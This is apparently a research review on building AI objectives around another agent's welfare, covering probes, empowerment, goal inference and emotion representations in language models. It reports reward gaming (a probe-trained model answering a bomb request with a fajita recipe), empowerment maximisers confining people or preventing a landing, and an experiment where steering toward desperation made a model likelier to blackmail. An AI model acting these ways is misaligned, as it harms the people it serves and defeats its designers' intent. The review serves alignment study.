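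*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments in which probes for harmfulness or dishonesty provided the only training signal for better behaviour, while another term in the training objective kept the models close to their original behaviour on harmless requests. The researchers trained the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, then used them to train two models that initially complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. Unlike Goodfire's probes, these ran on the model being trained, and they reduced harmful behaviour substantially only when the researchers kept updating them.

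The trained models rarely refused. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the altered Llama explained that a "bomb" could be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer was harmless, as the researchers intended, but the probes did not determine how the model would become harmless. A model could likewise satisfy a reward for B's welfare in ways its designers did not expect.

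Other researchers build reward models, which score an AI's responses, from sparse autoencoder features. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the directions related to human preferences and trains a small scoring system on them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lets developers adjust the weight of individual features, so they could in principle turn down a feature that rewarded flattery. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further work, including methods that let models learn from their own internal signals without outside reward.

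Goodfire wants eventually to control what a model learns from each example, which it calls "intentional design". Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates this with a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on such text makes a model better at maths and more likely to talk like a pirate. To see both effects, the company calculates a score for each sparse autoencoder feature $k$,

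$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}\; d_k^{\top}\,\nabla_{h_t} L,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text, $z_{k,t}$ is the feature's activity at position $t$, $d_k$ is its direction in the network, and $\nabla_{h_t} L$ is how the training error would change with the activity there. Developers could then keep the maths and discard the pirate. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model finds another way to learn the style. Goodfire reports that other algorithms can make the selection, though so far mostly for simple behaviours.

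In the process that Turner describes, a reward for B's smile can strengthen both "B is smiling" and "B is happy". With a reliable version of Goodfire's method, engineers could strengthen only "B is happy". They would still need to recognise the right feature, and Goodfire acknowledges that the meaning of a network's components can drift during training.

No published experiment appears to train an AI with a reward read from its own representation of another agent's welfare. The closest is *MICA* (2026), which trains a model for emotional support. It describes a user's unmet needs for empathy with three numbers and rewards the model when a reply moves those numbers closer to zero. But the training environment tracks these numbers, and the reward doesn't depend on how the model itself represents the user.

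## Defining the target without giving its location

Engineers who search A's network for the concept of B's welfare have to be able to recognise it. Two other proposals replace the concept with a mathematical definition, which a designer can write before A has learned anything. Cannell would have A increase B's empowerment and leave B to decide how to use it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* would have A search its world model for anything that behaves like an agent and infer what that agent is trying to achieve.

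### How to calculate empowerment

An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry about the state that follows them. If $M$ is B's move and $S'$ is the state afterwards, B's empowerment is

$$E_B = \max_{p(m)} I(M;S') = \max_{p(m)}\big[H(S') - H(S'\mid M)\big],$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of each move and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain an observer would be about the outcome. The second is how uncertain the observer would still be after learning B's move.

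Suppose B is on a tiled floor and can stay put or step left, right or forward, so its four moves lead to four different tiles. If B makes each move a quarter of the time, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and loses all of it on learning the move, so $E_B$ is 2 bits. If walls block the tiles to the left and right, B stays put when it tries to go there. It can then reach only two tiles, and $E_B$ falls to 1 bit. If the floor were so slippery that every move sent B to a random tile, $E_B$ would be 0, because B's moves would make no difference.

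The formula takes a maximum because some moves may duplicate each other. With the walls in place, three of B's four moves have the same result, and choosing each of the four equally often would convey only 0.81 bits. B conveys the full bit by stepping forward half the time. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Choosing each action equally often would convey less than 0.1 bits, even though the agent can choose between two outcomes.

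In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a proof of this for sequences of moves.

The formula also works under the symmetries that make a fixed address fail. If A's units swap places, or a rotation mixes them, each state gets a new description but distinct states stay distinct, so B's moves carry the same information about them. A designer can therefore define $E_B$ without knowing how A's network will arrange its representation of the world.

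### Why more options should suit most goals

Cannell relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to want the same means, such as money and knowledge. A can secure these for B without knowing whether B plans to write novels or climb mountains. A also doesn't need to predict how B's values will change, which matters to Cannell because small errors in a detailed model of someone's values would grow over time.

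He expresses the argument as a limit. Suppose B values a future at

$$\sum_t \beta^t\, V(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much B likes it, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that sets how much B cares about later times. Cannell argues that for a wide range of values $V$, the plan that best serves B approaches the plan that gives B the most power as $\beta$ approaches 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5 per year, events ten years away count for about a thousandth as much as events today, and B has little reason to save. If $\beta$ is 0.99, they count for 90% as much.

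*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a 2019 theorem by Turner and colleagues that gives this some mathematical support. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three similar rooms. If B is equally likely to prefer any of the four, the second door is the right choice three times out of four. The theorem extends this reasoning to environments with certain symmetries, where most goals favour the action that leads to more possible futures. But if B wants the single room, the extra rooms don't help.

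*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a related result for assistants. If an assistant looks far enough ahead, a version of empowerment is a lower bound on the (squared) reward that a person gets on average across all possible goals. The proof assumes that every way of dividing value among the states of the world is equally likely. Human goals aren't spread that evenly. Almost everyone wants to avoid pain, and almost nobody cares how dust settles on the floor, so a guarantee for the average goal may be weak for B.

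### Agents that help without knowing the goal

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to help another without knowing what the other wanted. They trained a "leader" to pursue a goal and stopped its learning. They then trained a second agent, the "altruist", with a reward that depended on how much choice the leader had.

They measured choice in three ways: the number of states the leader could reach within $n$ steps, the entropy of where it would be after $n$ steps, and the entropy of its next move. The entropy measures use the leader's usual behaviour instead of searching for the most informative pattern of moves, so an altruist can estimate them by watching the leader. To compute the leader's empowerment, the altruist would need to know all the leader's possible actions and have a simulator to try them in.

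In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the altruist stood on a switch that held a door open. Altruists that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, although apples were not part of their reward. In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end. Altruists with long horizons stayed out of the way, but some with short horizons blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and blocked the dead end at 3 and 12, so none of these horizons worked in both grids.

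The next test was a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3% of the maximum possible choice and earned 94.3% of the maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. Altruists trained only to increase the leader's choice helped it about as much as agents that shared its reward.

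In a game of tag, three altruists protected the leader from its pursuers better than agents trained on the leader's own reward did. The researchers think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches the leader.

In the foraging and tag games, the measure was the entropy of the leader's next move, computed directly from the leader's policy, the rule it used to choose moves. This entropy is low when the leader knows exactly what it wants and has a clear path to it, so an agent that relied too heavily on the measure could raise B's score by keeping B undecided.

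Cannell cites these experiments as early evidence for his proposal, but he says the agents avoid the circuit-grounding problem because they have no complex learned world model. In the grid worlds, for instance, the altruist always receives the leader's position as an input. The researchers know where that input is, so a fixed address works. A robot that learned about people through a camera would have no input that always gave a person's position.

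*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person. For each training example, the method takes the longest continuation of the person's code whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and successive pieces of code had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the assistant would learn to write the first three, whose combined probability is 0.65, and stop before the fourth, which would lower it to 0.26.

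The method assumes that predictable text gives the person little control over what happens next, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. The assistant therefore doesn't need to infer what program the person wants. Cannell's idea is closer to estimating what the finished program would enable the person to do, which this method doesn't do.

### Power that nobody can use

Byrnes objected that empowerment can be high even when a person doesn't know they are in control. Suppose an AI thinks of 10,000 possible futures for the universe and chooses one according to how many times Byrnes blinks in the next hour. If he could in principle blink any of the required number of times, his actions would carry about 13 bits of information about the future. He would be extremely powerful by this measure, but he couldn't use that power to get anything he wanted.

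Cannell replied that empowerment covers everything a person could do in a given state, not just one arbitrary action. The AI would have to consider what Byrnes could do in each of the 10,000 futures and choose the one that left him the most options. He added that nobody could compute this exactly and that a real system would need an efficient approximation.

His reply works if the blinking matters for only an hour, since the options Byrnes has over the rest of his life would count for much more. It doesn't work if the AI keeps letting meaningless actions decide things. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) constructs a case of this kind. A person stands in a hub surrounded by $N$ rooms, next to a board of $m$ pixels that they can switch on and off. A robot can make either the pixels or the doors work, but not both.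 If we count every distinguishable history over $T$ steps, the two arrangements give the person

$$T\log_2(m+1) \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2(NT+1)$$

bits of empowerment respectively. With 15 pixels, 10 rooms and 10 steps, the working pixels give 40 bits and the working doors give 6.7. A robot that maximised empowerment would lock someone who wanted to visit one of the rooms in the hub with the pixel board.

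A reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* described a more extreme version, in which the AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but could not steer the outcome towards anything they valued.

In his essay, Cannell acknowledges a similar flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as already yours, although you could never work out what to type. He suggests counting only what an agent could realistically work out and do. This would probably exclude the blinks and the encrypted box too. But A would then need to know what B understands about its own situation, and would have to get that from its learned model of B.

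### Rivals, spending and suffering

Byrnes also pointed out that a person can gain power at other people's expense, and asked whether there was a collective version of empowerment. Cannell answered that an AI serving several people would have to combine their utilities, perhaps with an approximation of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the losses they impose on the others. He correctly noted that any other target would need something similar, but counting people's options still doesn't determine how to divide those options among them.

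Power is also useful mainly because people can spend it. Byrnes worries that an AI that always wanted him to have more options later would never want him to use up the options he had now, and might even try to make him stop wanting to. Assistance via Empowerment reports a simple form of this in a game where a human pilot tries to land a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. A copilot that gave too much weight to empowerment kept the craft hovering, since landing would have reduced the pilot's options.

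Cannell thinks the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing, landing safely would give the pilot more options than hovering. Cannell would leave choices such as spending $100 on a good meal to a learned model of short-term wishes. He also suggested having the AI maximise people's power until a set date, such as 2048, after which its goal would not depend on how they used that power. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised, provided the AI's goal stayed stable.

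Suffering is harder to account for in terms of empowerment. Cannell expects an AI that maximised your empowerment to make you rich and immortal, and to leave your happiness to you. It would relieve pain to the extent that the pain limited what you could do. He admits that it would be very reluctant to let anyone die, which could be a problem for people who were still suffering. In a later discussion, a commenter imagined one button that would let him be tortured in 100 new ways whenever he chose, and another that would do the same for 100 new pleasures. The buttons are equally good if you only count reachable states, but he would press only the second. A compassionate agent has to know which states feel bad, and the other proposals are meant to find that information in A's world model.

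### Searching the world model for agents

The second approach tries to recover what B wants, including which states B would avoid. *Finding Goals in the World Model* draws on PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. It assumes an AI with separate parts for predicting the world and for choosing actions. While the world model learns, one program searches it for agents, a second identifies the human operator, and a third infers the operator's utility function. Once the estimate is good enough, the part that chooses actions starts to pursue that utility function.

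To judge whether B is pursuing a particular utility function $U$, the method compares B's policy $\pi$ with random policies $\pi'$:

$$g(U,\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\bar U(\pi') \ge \bar U(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $\bar U$ is the utility a policy would achieve on average across the worlds that the AI considers possible. If only one random policy in about a thousand does as well as B, then $g$ is 10. The method treats $g$ as a measure of intelligence relative to that goal.

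A high $g$ isn't enough, because for almost any behaviour one can invent a goal that it achieves perfectly. The method therefore favours simple goals. If $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, then

$$P(U\mid\pi) \propto 2^{\,g(U,\pi)-K(U)}.$$

Suppose B has played many games, and the AI considers three explanations. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

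| Possible goal | Random policies that do as well as B | $g$ | $K$ | $g-K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 1 in a billion | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Smile as much as possible | 1 in a thousand | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Make exactly the moves B made | 1 in a trillion | 40 | 200 | −160 |

Winning is about 33,000 times as probable a goal as smiling, because their scores differ by 15 bits. If B makes an occasional blunder, the method doesn't have to conclude that B wanted to blunder, because a slightly lower $g$ for winning usually reduces the score less than adding a special exception to the goal would. But this works only if people come close enough to pursuing a consistent goal. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that the simplest goal that fits someone's behaviour might be one they would reject.

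The search will also find agents other than B. A chess program may look more intelligent than a person and have a simpler goal, and even evolution or a thermometer might count as an agent. A classifier therefore has to recognise the operator reliably. Kosoy's proposal narrows the search further by looking for agents causally responsible for the AI's existence, which would rule out most chess programs but could leave several human engineers.

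The calculation also requires enormous computing power. If B has four possible moves in each of 20 situations, there are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, policies that choose one move per situation. For each candidate goal, the AI would have to imagine replacing B's policy with many of these and predict the results. Finding the shortest program for a goal is impossible in general, so a practical system would have to approximate it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes a small implementation with only a few possible policies, environments and goals, and an agent that is separate from its environment.

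### What A still has to find

Both definitions refer to B, so A needs some way to identify B and B's actions in its world model. In a comment on *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, Cannell names identifying the right agents as a major caveat to his proposal. He doesn't think A should empower individual human brains, because people care about each other. He would rather it empower humanity, or agents in general, although this depends on where one agent ends and another begins. Empowerment simplifies what A has to find, but A still needs proxy matching to find it.

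The search for agents faces the same difficulty earlier, because it has to identify the programs in A's world model before it can score them. Kosoy's theory does this with a mathematical tool called the bridge transform. Roughly, it checks whether the AI's knowledge of the world is consistent with a given computation having produced a different output. If a calculator shows the right answer to a sum, a different output would contradict what the AI knows, so the computation must have run. But the transform applies to beliefs in a particular mathematical form, and nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify every program that a neural network's world model represents. In an update to *Finding Goals in the World Model*, one of its authors says the key difficulty in carrying out the plan is identifying agents and being able to replace them with hypothetical ones.

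A reader of the post asked why anyone who could recognise agents in a network would need so much mathematics. Such a person could choose the set of preferences that became active when the AI talked to the operator or watched the operator on camera. This would take much less computation than comparing trillions of policies, but it would again use a rough signal, the operator's presence, to locate a learned representation.

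## Whether a network holds one variable for what another agent wants

Choosing the preferences that become active when an AI talks to its operator works only if the AI's network holds those preferences in a form that can be selected. Proxy matching and wiring by hand rely on the same assumption. Cannell thinks the assumption is safe because an agent that predicts people well has to model what they value. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, disputed this in September 2022, soon after Cannell published his essay.

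### Several accurate models of one person

Steiner objected that there are many ways to model a person accurately. A could model B as a homeostat, a system that, like a thermostat, keeps quantities such as body temperature within limits. It could use revealed preferences, the wants that economists infer from what people buy. It could also treat B and B's phone as a single system. Any of these models might predict B well, but most contain no variable that an AI ought to serve. An AI that served the homeostat would keep B warm and fed but ignore B's wish to finish a novel. An AI that served B's revealed preferences would keep supplying cigarettes after B had decided to quit. The most consistent goal of B and the phone together might be to keep B scrolling.

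Steiner conceded part of Cannell's case by the end of their exchange. Accuracy rules out some models. The homeostat can't explain why B skips lunch to finish a game, so an A that has to predict such behavior needs something more. But a large network can use one model for B's meals, another for B's shopping and a third for B's evenings online, so better predictions might add candidates for what B wants.

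### One behaviour, two opposite goals

A preference for simple explanations might seem to decide between the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't if the only evidence is behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the scores into behaviour $\pi$:

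$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, $\pi$. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer can't assume that the planner always picks the best action. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Suppose B can make a winning move or a losing move, and always makes the winning one. At least three explanations fit.

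| Explanation | Score for winning move | Score for losing move | How B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wants to win and plays well | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest score |
| B wants to lose and always gets it wrong | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest score |
| B wants nothing and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Makes the same move regardless |

More games won't help, because the first two explanations make the same prediction every time. Simplicity doesn't help much either. If $-p$ is the planner that treats $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$, then

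$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so anyone can turn an explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, which makes it only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the simplest explanations include degenerate ones like the third, and that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases is more complex than these.

If A accepted the second explanation, it would help B lose. Without further assumptions, whatever A does could be at least half as bad as its worst possible mistake, under some reward function that fits everything A has seen.

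The argument has a gap, because the length of an explanation depends on the computer language that expresses it, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that the right answer won't be very short in a reasonable language. Their result also shows only that A needs some assumption that behaviour can't supply, not that A will get B's wants wrong.

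*Finding Goals in the World Model* makes such an assumption when it scores a possible goal by comparing how well B achieves it with how well random policies do. If B always wins, almost any policy is better at losing, so "B wants to lose" gets a score near zero. But the method may then count B's regular lapses, such as the cigarettes, as things B wants. People seem to share subtler assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that we must share normative assumptions. Cannell and Byrnes both think that people start from their own minds when they try to understand others, which would be a natural source of these shared assumptions.

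### Wants that refer to nothing in another model

Even if A knows what B wants in B's own terms, those terms may not correspond to anything in A's model. John Wentworth raised this difficulty in his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern latent variables, things that they infer and can't directly sense, such as trees or other people's happiness. People also want these things to be real. Someone who wants a friend to be happy won't be satisfied if the friend smiles without being happy.

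But people's models of the world contain mistakes. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A will make bad predictions if it uses that person's model, but its own model may have no variable for the ghosts' happiness. A variable for whether B is getting what it wants depends on variables for the things B wants, so it is easy to define when B wants a toy but hard when B wants to please a ghost.

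Asking people to choose between outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank worlds low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but they rank worlds with equally bad killing higher if the pictures don't show it. The AI may conclude that people want killings to stay out of the news. Choices also don't reveal some values at all, such as how much you care about the happiness of people whose lives you will never affect.

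Wentworth has since worked out when two models are certain to share a variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable $\Lambda$ is guaranteed to be a function of the other's if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

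The first condition, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the observations have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the same reading, and the details of the two halves are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions would give the guarantee, if the other agent's variables also explain what the observations have in common.

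B's mood at a particular moment tends to fail this test. Let $X_1$ be B's face and $X_2$ B's words. When B loses and smiles politely, the face alone doesn't reveal the mood, so redundancy fails. B's lasting tastes are more likely to pass. If $X_1$ is everything B did in spring and $X_2$ everything B did in autumn, either is probably enough to tell that B loves chess. Wentworth and Lorell use the same approach with a loaded die, whose bias one can estimate from either of two batches of 500 rolls but not from a single roll. Two models of B are therefore more certain to agree about what B generally likes than about how B feels now.

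A variable that fails the test may still have a counterpart in the other model, but this isn't guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell believe that minds largely converge on similar concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies had to consider every conceivable meaning.

### When training recovers the hidden variables

Training biases neural networks towards simple solutions, which might lead them to the right variables even without such a guarantee. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, examine this mathematically. They treat every hidden variable as 1 or −1, and measure the complexity of a calculation by its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together in one term.

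To see how this bears on B, let $z_1$ be 1 if B is pleased and −1 if B is displeased. Let $z_2$ be 1 if B shows its feelings and −1 if B hides them by showing the opposite. B's expression, with 1 for a smile and −1 for a frown, is then

$$e = z_1 z_2.$$

A could store $z_1$ and $z_2$, and multiply them to predict B's expression, $e$. It could instead store $e$ and $z_2$, and multiply those whenever it needs to know whether B is pleased, since $z_1 = e\,z_2$. Both versions of A have the same information and make the same predictions, but only the first has a variable for B's pleasure.

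The tasks that A learns determine which version is simpler. Predicting whether B will ask for another game takes one variable in the first version and a product of two in the second. The reverse is true for predicting B's expression. If A spends most of its time predicting expressions, the second version is simpler, and A will have no single variable for B's pleasure, although A can always work out that pleasure.

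Zhang and colleagues prove that storing hidden variables doesn't make a network simpler if it has only one task. With many tasks, the variables are worth storing once the total reduction in complexity across the tasks exceeds the square of the number of variables. For example, if there are 10 hidden variables and each task becomes simpler by one degree, more than 100 tasks are enough. If the tasks are sampled uniformly from all possible tasks, every way of encoding the variables is equally good on average. But if simple tasks are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers the true variables as the number of tasks grows.

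This supports Cannell's expectation that a rich social life would give A a variable for what others want, because A would face many tasks for which that variable was useful. But the theorem recovers the variables only up to order and sign, so A might store "B is displeased", and an objective that treated this variable as B's satisfaction would reward B's misery. The theorem also assumes that the observations fully determine the hidden variables, but B may sometimes hide its disappointment perfectly. Finally, in some architectures, a scrambled version of the variables is the simplest to compute.

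The available experiments fit the idea that networks store what their tasks require. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learned linear transformations between pairs of networks trained to count, and used them to transfer the number of items from one network to the other. This worked across different starting weights and architectures, so the networks shared a variable even though its layout differed. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studied agents that cooperated with a new partner in each episode and had to infer the partner's hidden traits, such as how quickly it could do each task, from its behaviour. The agents modelled their partner only when it mattered.

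In another experiment, reported in *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* (2022), an artificial agent learned separate activity patterns for its own location and point of view and for those of a second agent, although its designers hadn't given it any categories of self and other. These results show that a network can learn about another agent without special machinery, but wants are harder to infer from movement than places, points of view and abilities are.

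### Beliefs inside language models

Research on whether language models understand other minds has mostly focused on beliefs. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves the marble to a box. A child or a model passes by predicting that Sally will look in the basket. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that they can pass without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A harder test is whether they understand how beliefs cause behaviour well enough to change someone's behaviour by changing that person's beliefs.

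Looking inside the network helps distinguish these possibilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Researchers gave them stories in which a character is wrong about where an object is, and trained linear probes on their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text. The models represented the character's belief separately from what the reader knew. The probes also worked on tasks other than the one they were trained on, and larger models represented beliefs more reliably.

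However, the representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while the representation of the reader's knowledge was fairly stable. An altruistic objective needs a representation of somebody else's mind, like the first one, and a readout fitted to one way of telling the story might fail on another.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tested whether such representations affect what a model does, using models that handle both images and text. The researchers chose the attention heads that best distinguished true beliefs from false ones, then pushed the activity of those heads in the direction the probes had found. The models became better at the belief tasks, which is evidence that they use this information.

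A model may still have no lasting variable for each character's belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that models number the characters, objects and states in a story in order of appearance and link the numbers into triples. If Sally is the first character, the marble the first object and the basket the first state, the triple is (1, 1, 1). When a question mentions Sally and the marble, the model uses their numbers to look up the state's number, and then retrieves the word "basket". On this account, the model can retrieve what Sally thinks when a question calls for it, and needs no neuron to represent her belief the rest of the time.

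Desires have received less attention than beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) covers them using two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and the researchers insert some of its internal activity into the second, which then answers a question about what a speaker believes, wants or intends. A correct answer about a desire shows that the activity contained enough information to work it out, but the second copy might have done some of that work itself. The fixed objective has no second model to interpret the activity and needs the answer as a number.

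### Whose emotion a network represents

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the most detailed picture of how a large model represents feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion (12 on each of 100 topics). For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed directions that varied in emotionally neutral text. The remaining direction for "happy" or "afraid" responded to situations that fit the emotion even when the text didn't name it.

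The researchers then examined dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another set, almost at right angles to the first, for the other person's. The same two sets applied whether the speaker was the user or the AI assistant, and the pattern was similar when the researchers replaced those labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2". *The Pain Axis* found the same ambiguity with harm.

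Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions, including in dialogues where a character hid its emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues it was right 76.0% of the time for hidden emotions and 38.6% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the classifier responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. If the model does keep a lasting record, they think it is either nonlinear or spread through stored information that the model looks up when needed.

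There is evidence that the model retrieves a person's emotion when the text refers to that person again. In 16 scenarios, the text gave two people different emotions and later mentioned each of them again. At a word such as "her", the representation of that person's emotion became active in the model's later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low.

A fixed readout from the "happy" direction would therefore track the happiness of whoever was relevant at that moment. A happy assistant or a happy character in a story could satisfy an objective connected to this readout while the user was miserable. To measure how B feels, a system would need a mechanism that makes the model focus on B and takes the reading at that moment. The social attention reflex does this in Byrnes's theory of the brain, and engineers would have to add something similar to Claude.

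These representations do influence behaviour. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. They then added an emotion direction to the model's activity while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity the model had chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen 77% of the time. In a separate test, adding "desperate" made an earlier version of the model more likely to blackmail someone, and adding "calm" made it less likely.

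These experiments show that emotion concepts can drive preferences in a trained network. However, they concern only the assistant's own choices. An activity that the model associates with bliss becomes more attractive to the assistant, but that doesn't make the assistant want other people to be blissful. For grounding, engineers would also want to know whether the direction for the other speaker's emotion can drive preferences, and whether it would make the model pursue that speaker's happiness. That direction seems to partly reflect how the current speaker might react to the emotion, so it may not be a clean measure of how the other speaker feels.

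### A want, a feeling and a person's good

One of Anthropic's prompts shows why it matters which variable a network has. A user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and are no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" direction became more active in the model's later layers, although the user still reported feeling great.

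The user feels good and wants more tablets, but what would be good for them is urgent medical help. An AI that aimed to keep the user feeling good might leave them alone, and one that aimed to give them what they want would supply the tablets. The model clearly has information about the danger, which partly determines what is good for the user. But a direction for terror isn't a variable for the user's good, because it would also respond to a frightened character in a novel who was safe.

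The proposed answers need different variables. Byrnes's mechanism detects feelings, whereas Cannell's original objective needs a variable for what other people value, which is closer to what they want. Aiming for B's empowerment is meant to avoid needing either variable.

A network trained to predict people is more likely to represent what they feel and want than what is good for them. B's feelings and wants affect what B does next, but what is good for B helps A predict B only if B knows about it or it has consequences that A can observe. An overdose makes B ill, which A can observe, but whether B would be better off in a different career may never affect anything A has to predict.

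In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) propose starting from feelings and the bodily states behind them. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, because behaviour also depends on the person's beliefs. A racing heart may be welcome as a sign of attraction but unwelcome as a sign of exertion. They suggest that an AI should model how people's feelings arise from signals inside the body, and that this might narrow down the possible explanations.

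Their theory begins with taxis, the way simple animals move towards food or away from danger by following a gradient. They suggest that evolution later turned the same process inward, so that animals navigate among states of their own bodies, and that pleasant and unpleasant feelings indicate the direction. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the relevant sensory neurons appear to signal

$$r(t) \approx \frac{d}{dt}\log\gamma\big(z(t)\big),$$

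where $z(t)$ is the worm's position and $\gamma$ is the concentration of whatever attracts it there. Because of the logarithm, the signal depends on relative change. A rise from 1 to 2 units in a second produces the same total signal as a rise from 10 to 20.

Sennesh and Ramstead chose this worm because it doesn't learn to associate events over time, so its movements show what attracts it now. A mouse or a person may instead be acting on what they expect later. This is a sensible way to separate values from beliefs, but it relies on an animal in which the problem hardly arises. The work is a proposal with a model of a worm, and they acknowledge that current methods still have trouble inferring a unique landscape from behaviour.

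If the hypothesis is right, it would supply an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. If an animal generally moves towards states that feel better to it, it can't be seeking misery and always failing to find it. A would also have fewer candidates to consider, because each would have to connect to a small number of bodily signals. But the hypothesis favours something close to Steiner's homeostat, which explains hunger and pain better than it explains an ambition to write a novel. People also choose things that feel bad. Someone who sits for weeks with a dying friend may be doing what they want, but an AI that knew only how they felt would try to get them to leave.

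## Whether a rough signal can pick out the right concept

Even if A's network has a variable for B's welfare, proxy matching has to pick it out from other variables that rise and fall with it. The choice depends on which variable the detector's errors favour. An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can go wrong even when the detectors are fairly good.

### Three cues and a concept of looking pleased

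Suppose B's welfare $W$ shows in its smile, its voice and its posture. Each cue correlates with welfare at 0.7, and for any given level of welfare the cues vary independently. A has a built-in detector for each cue, which correlates with that cue at 0.8. If every quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$C_i = 0.7\,W + e_i, \qquad D_i = 0.8\,C_i + n_i,$$

where $C_i$ is a cue, $D_i$ is its detector, and $e_i$ and $n_i$ are independent errors.

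The smile detector has a correlation of 0.8 with smiling but only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with welfare. If A had no other detector, matching would select A's concept of a smile.

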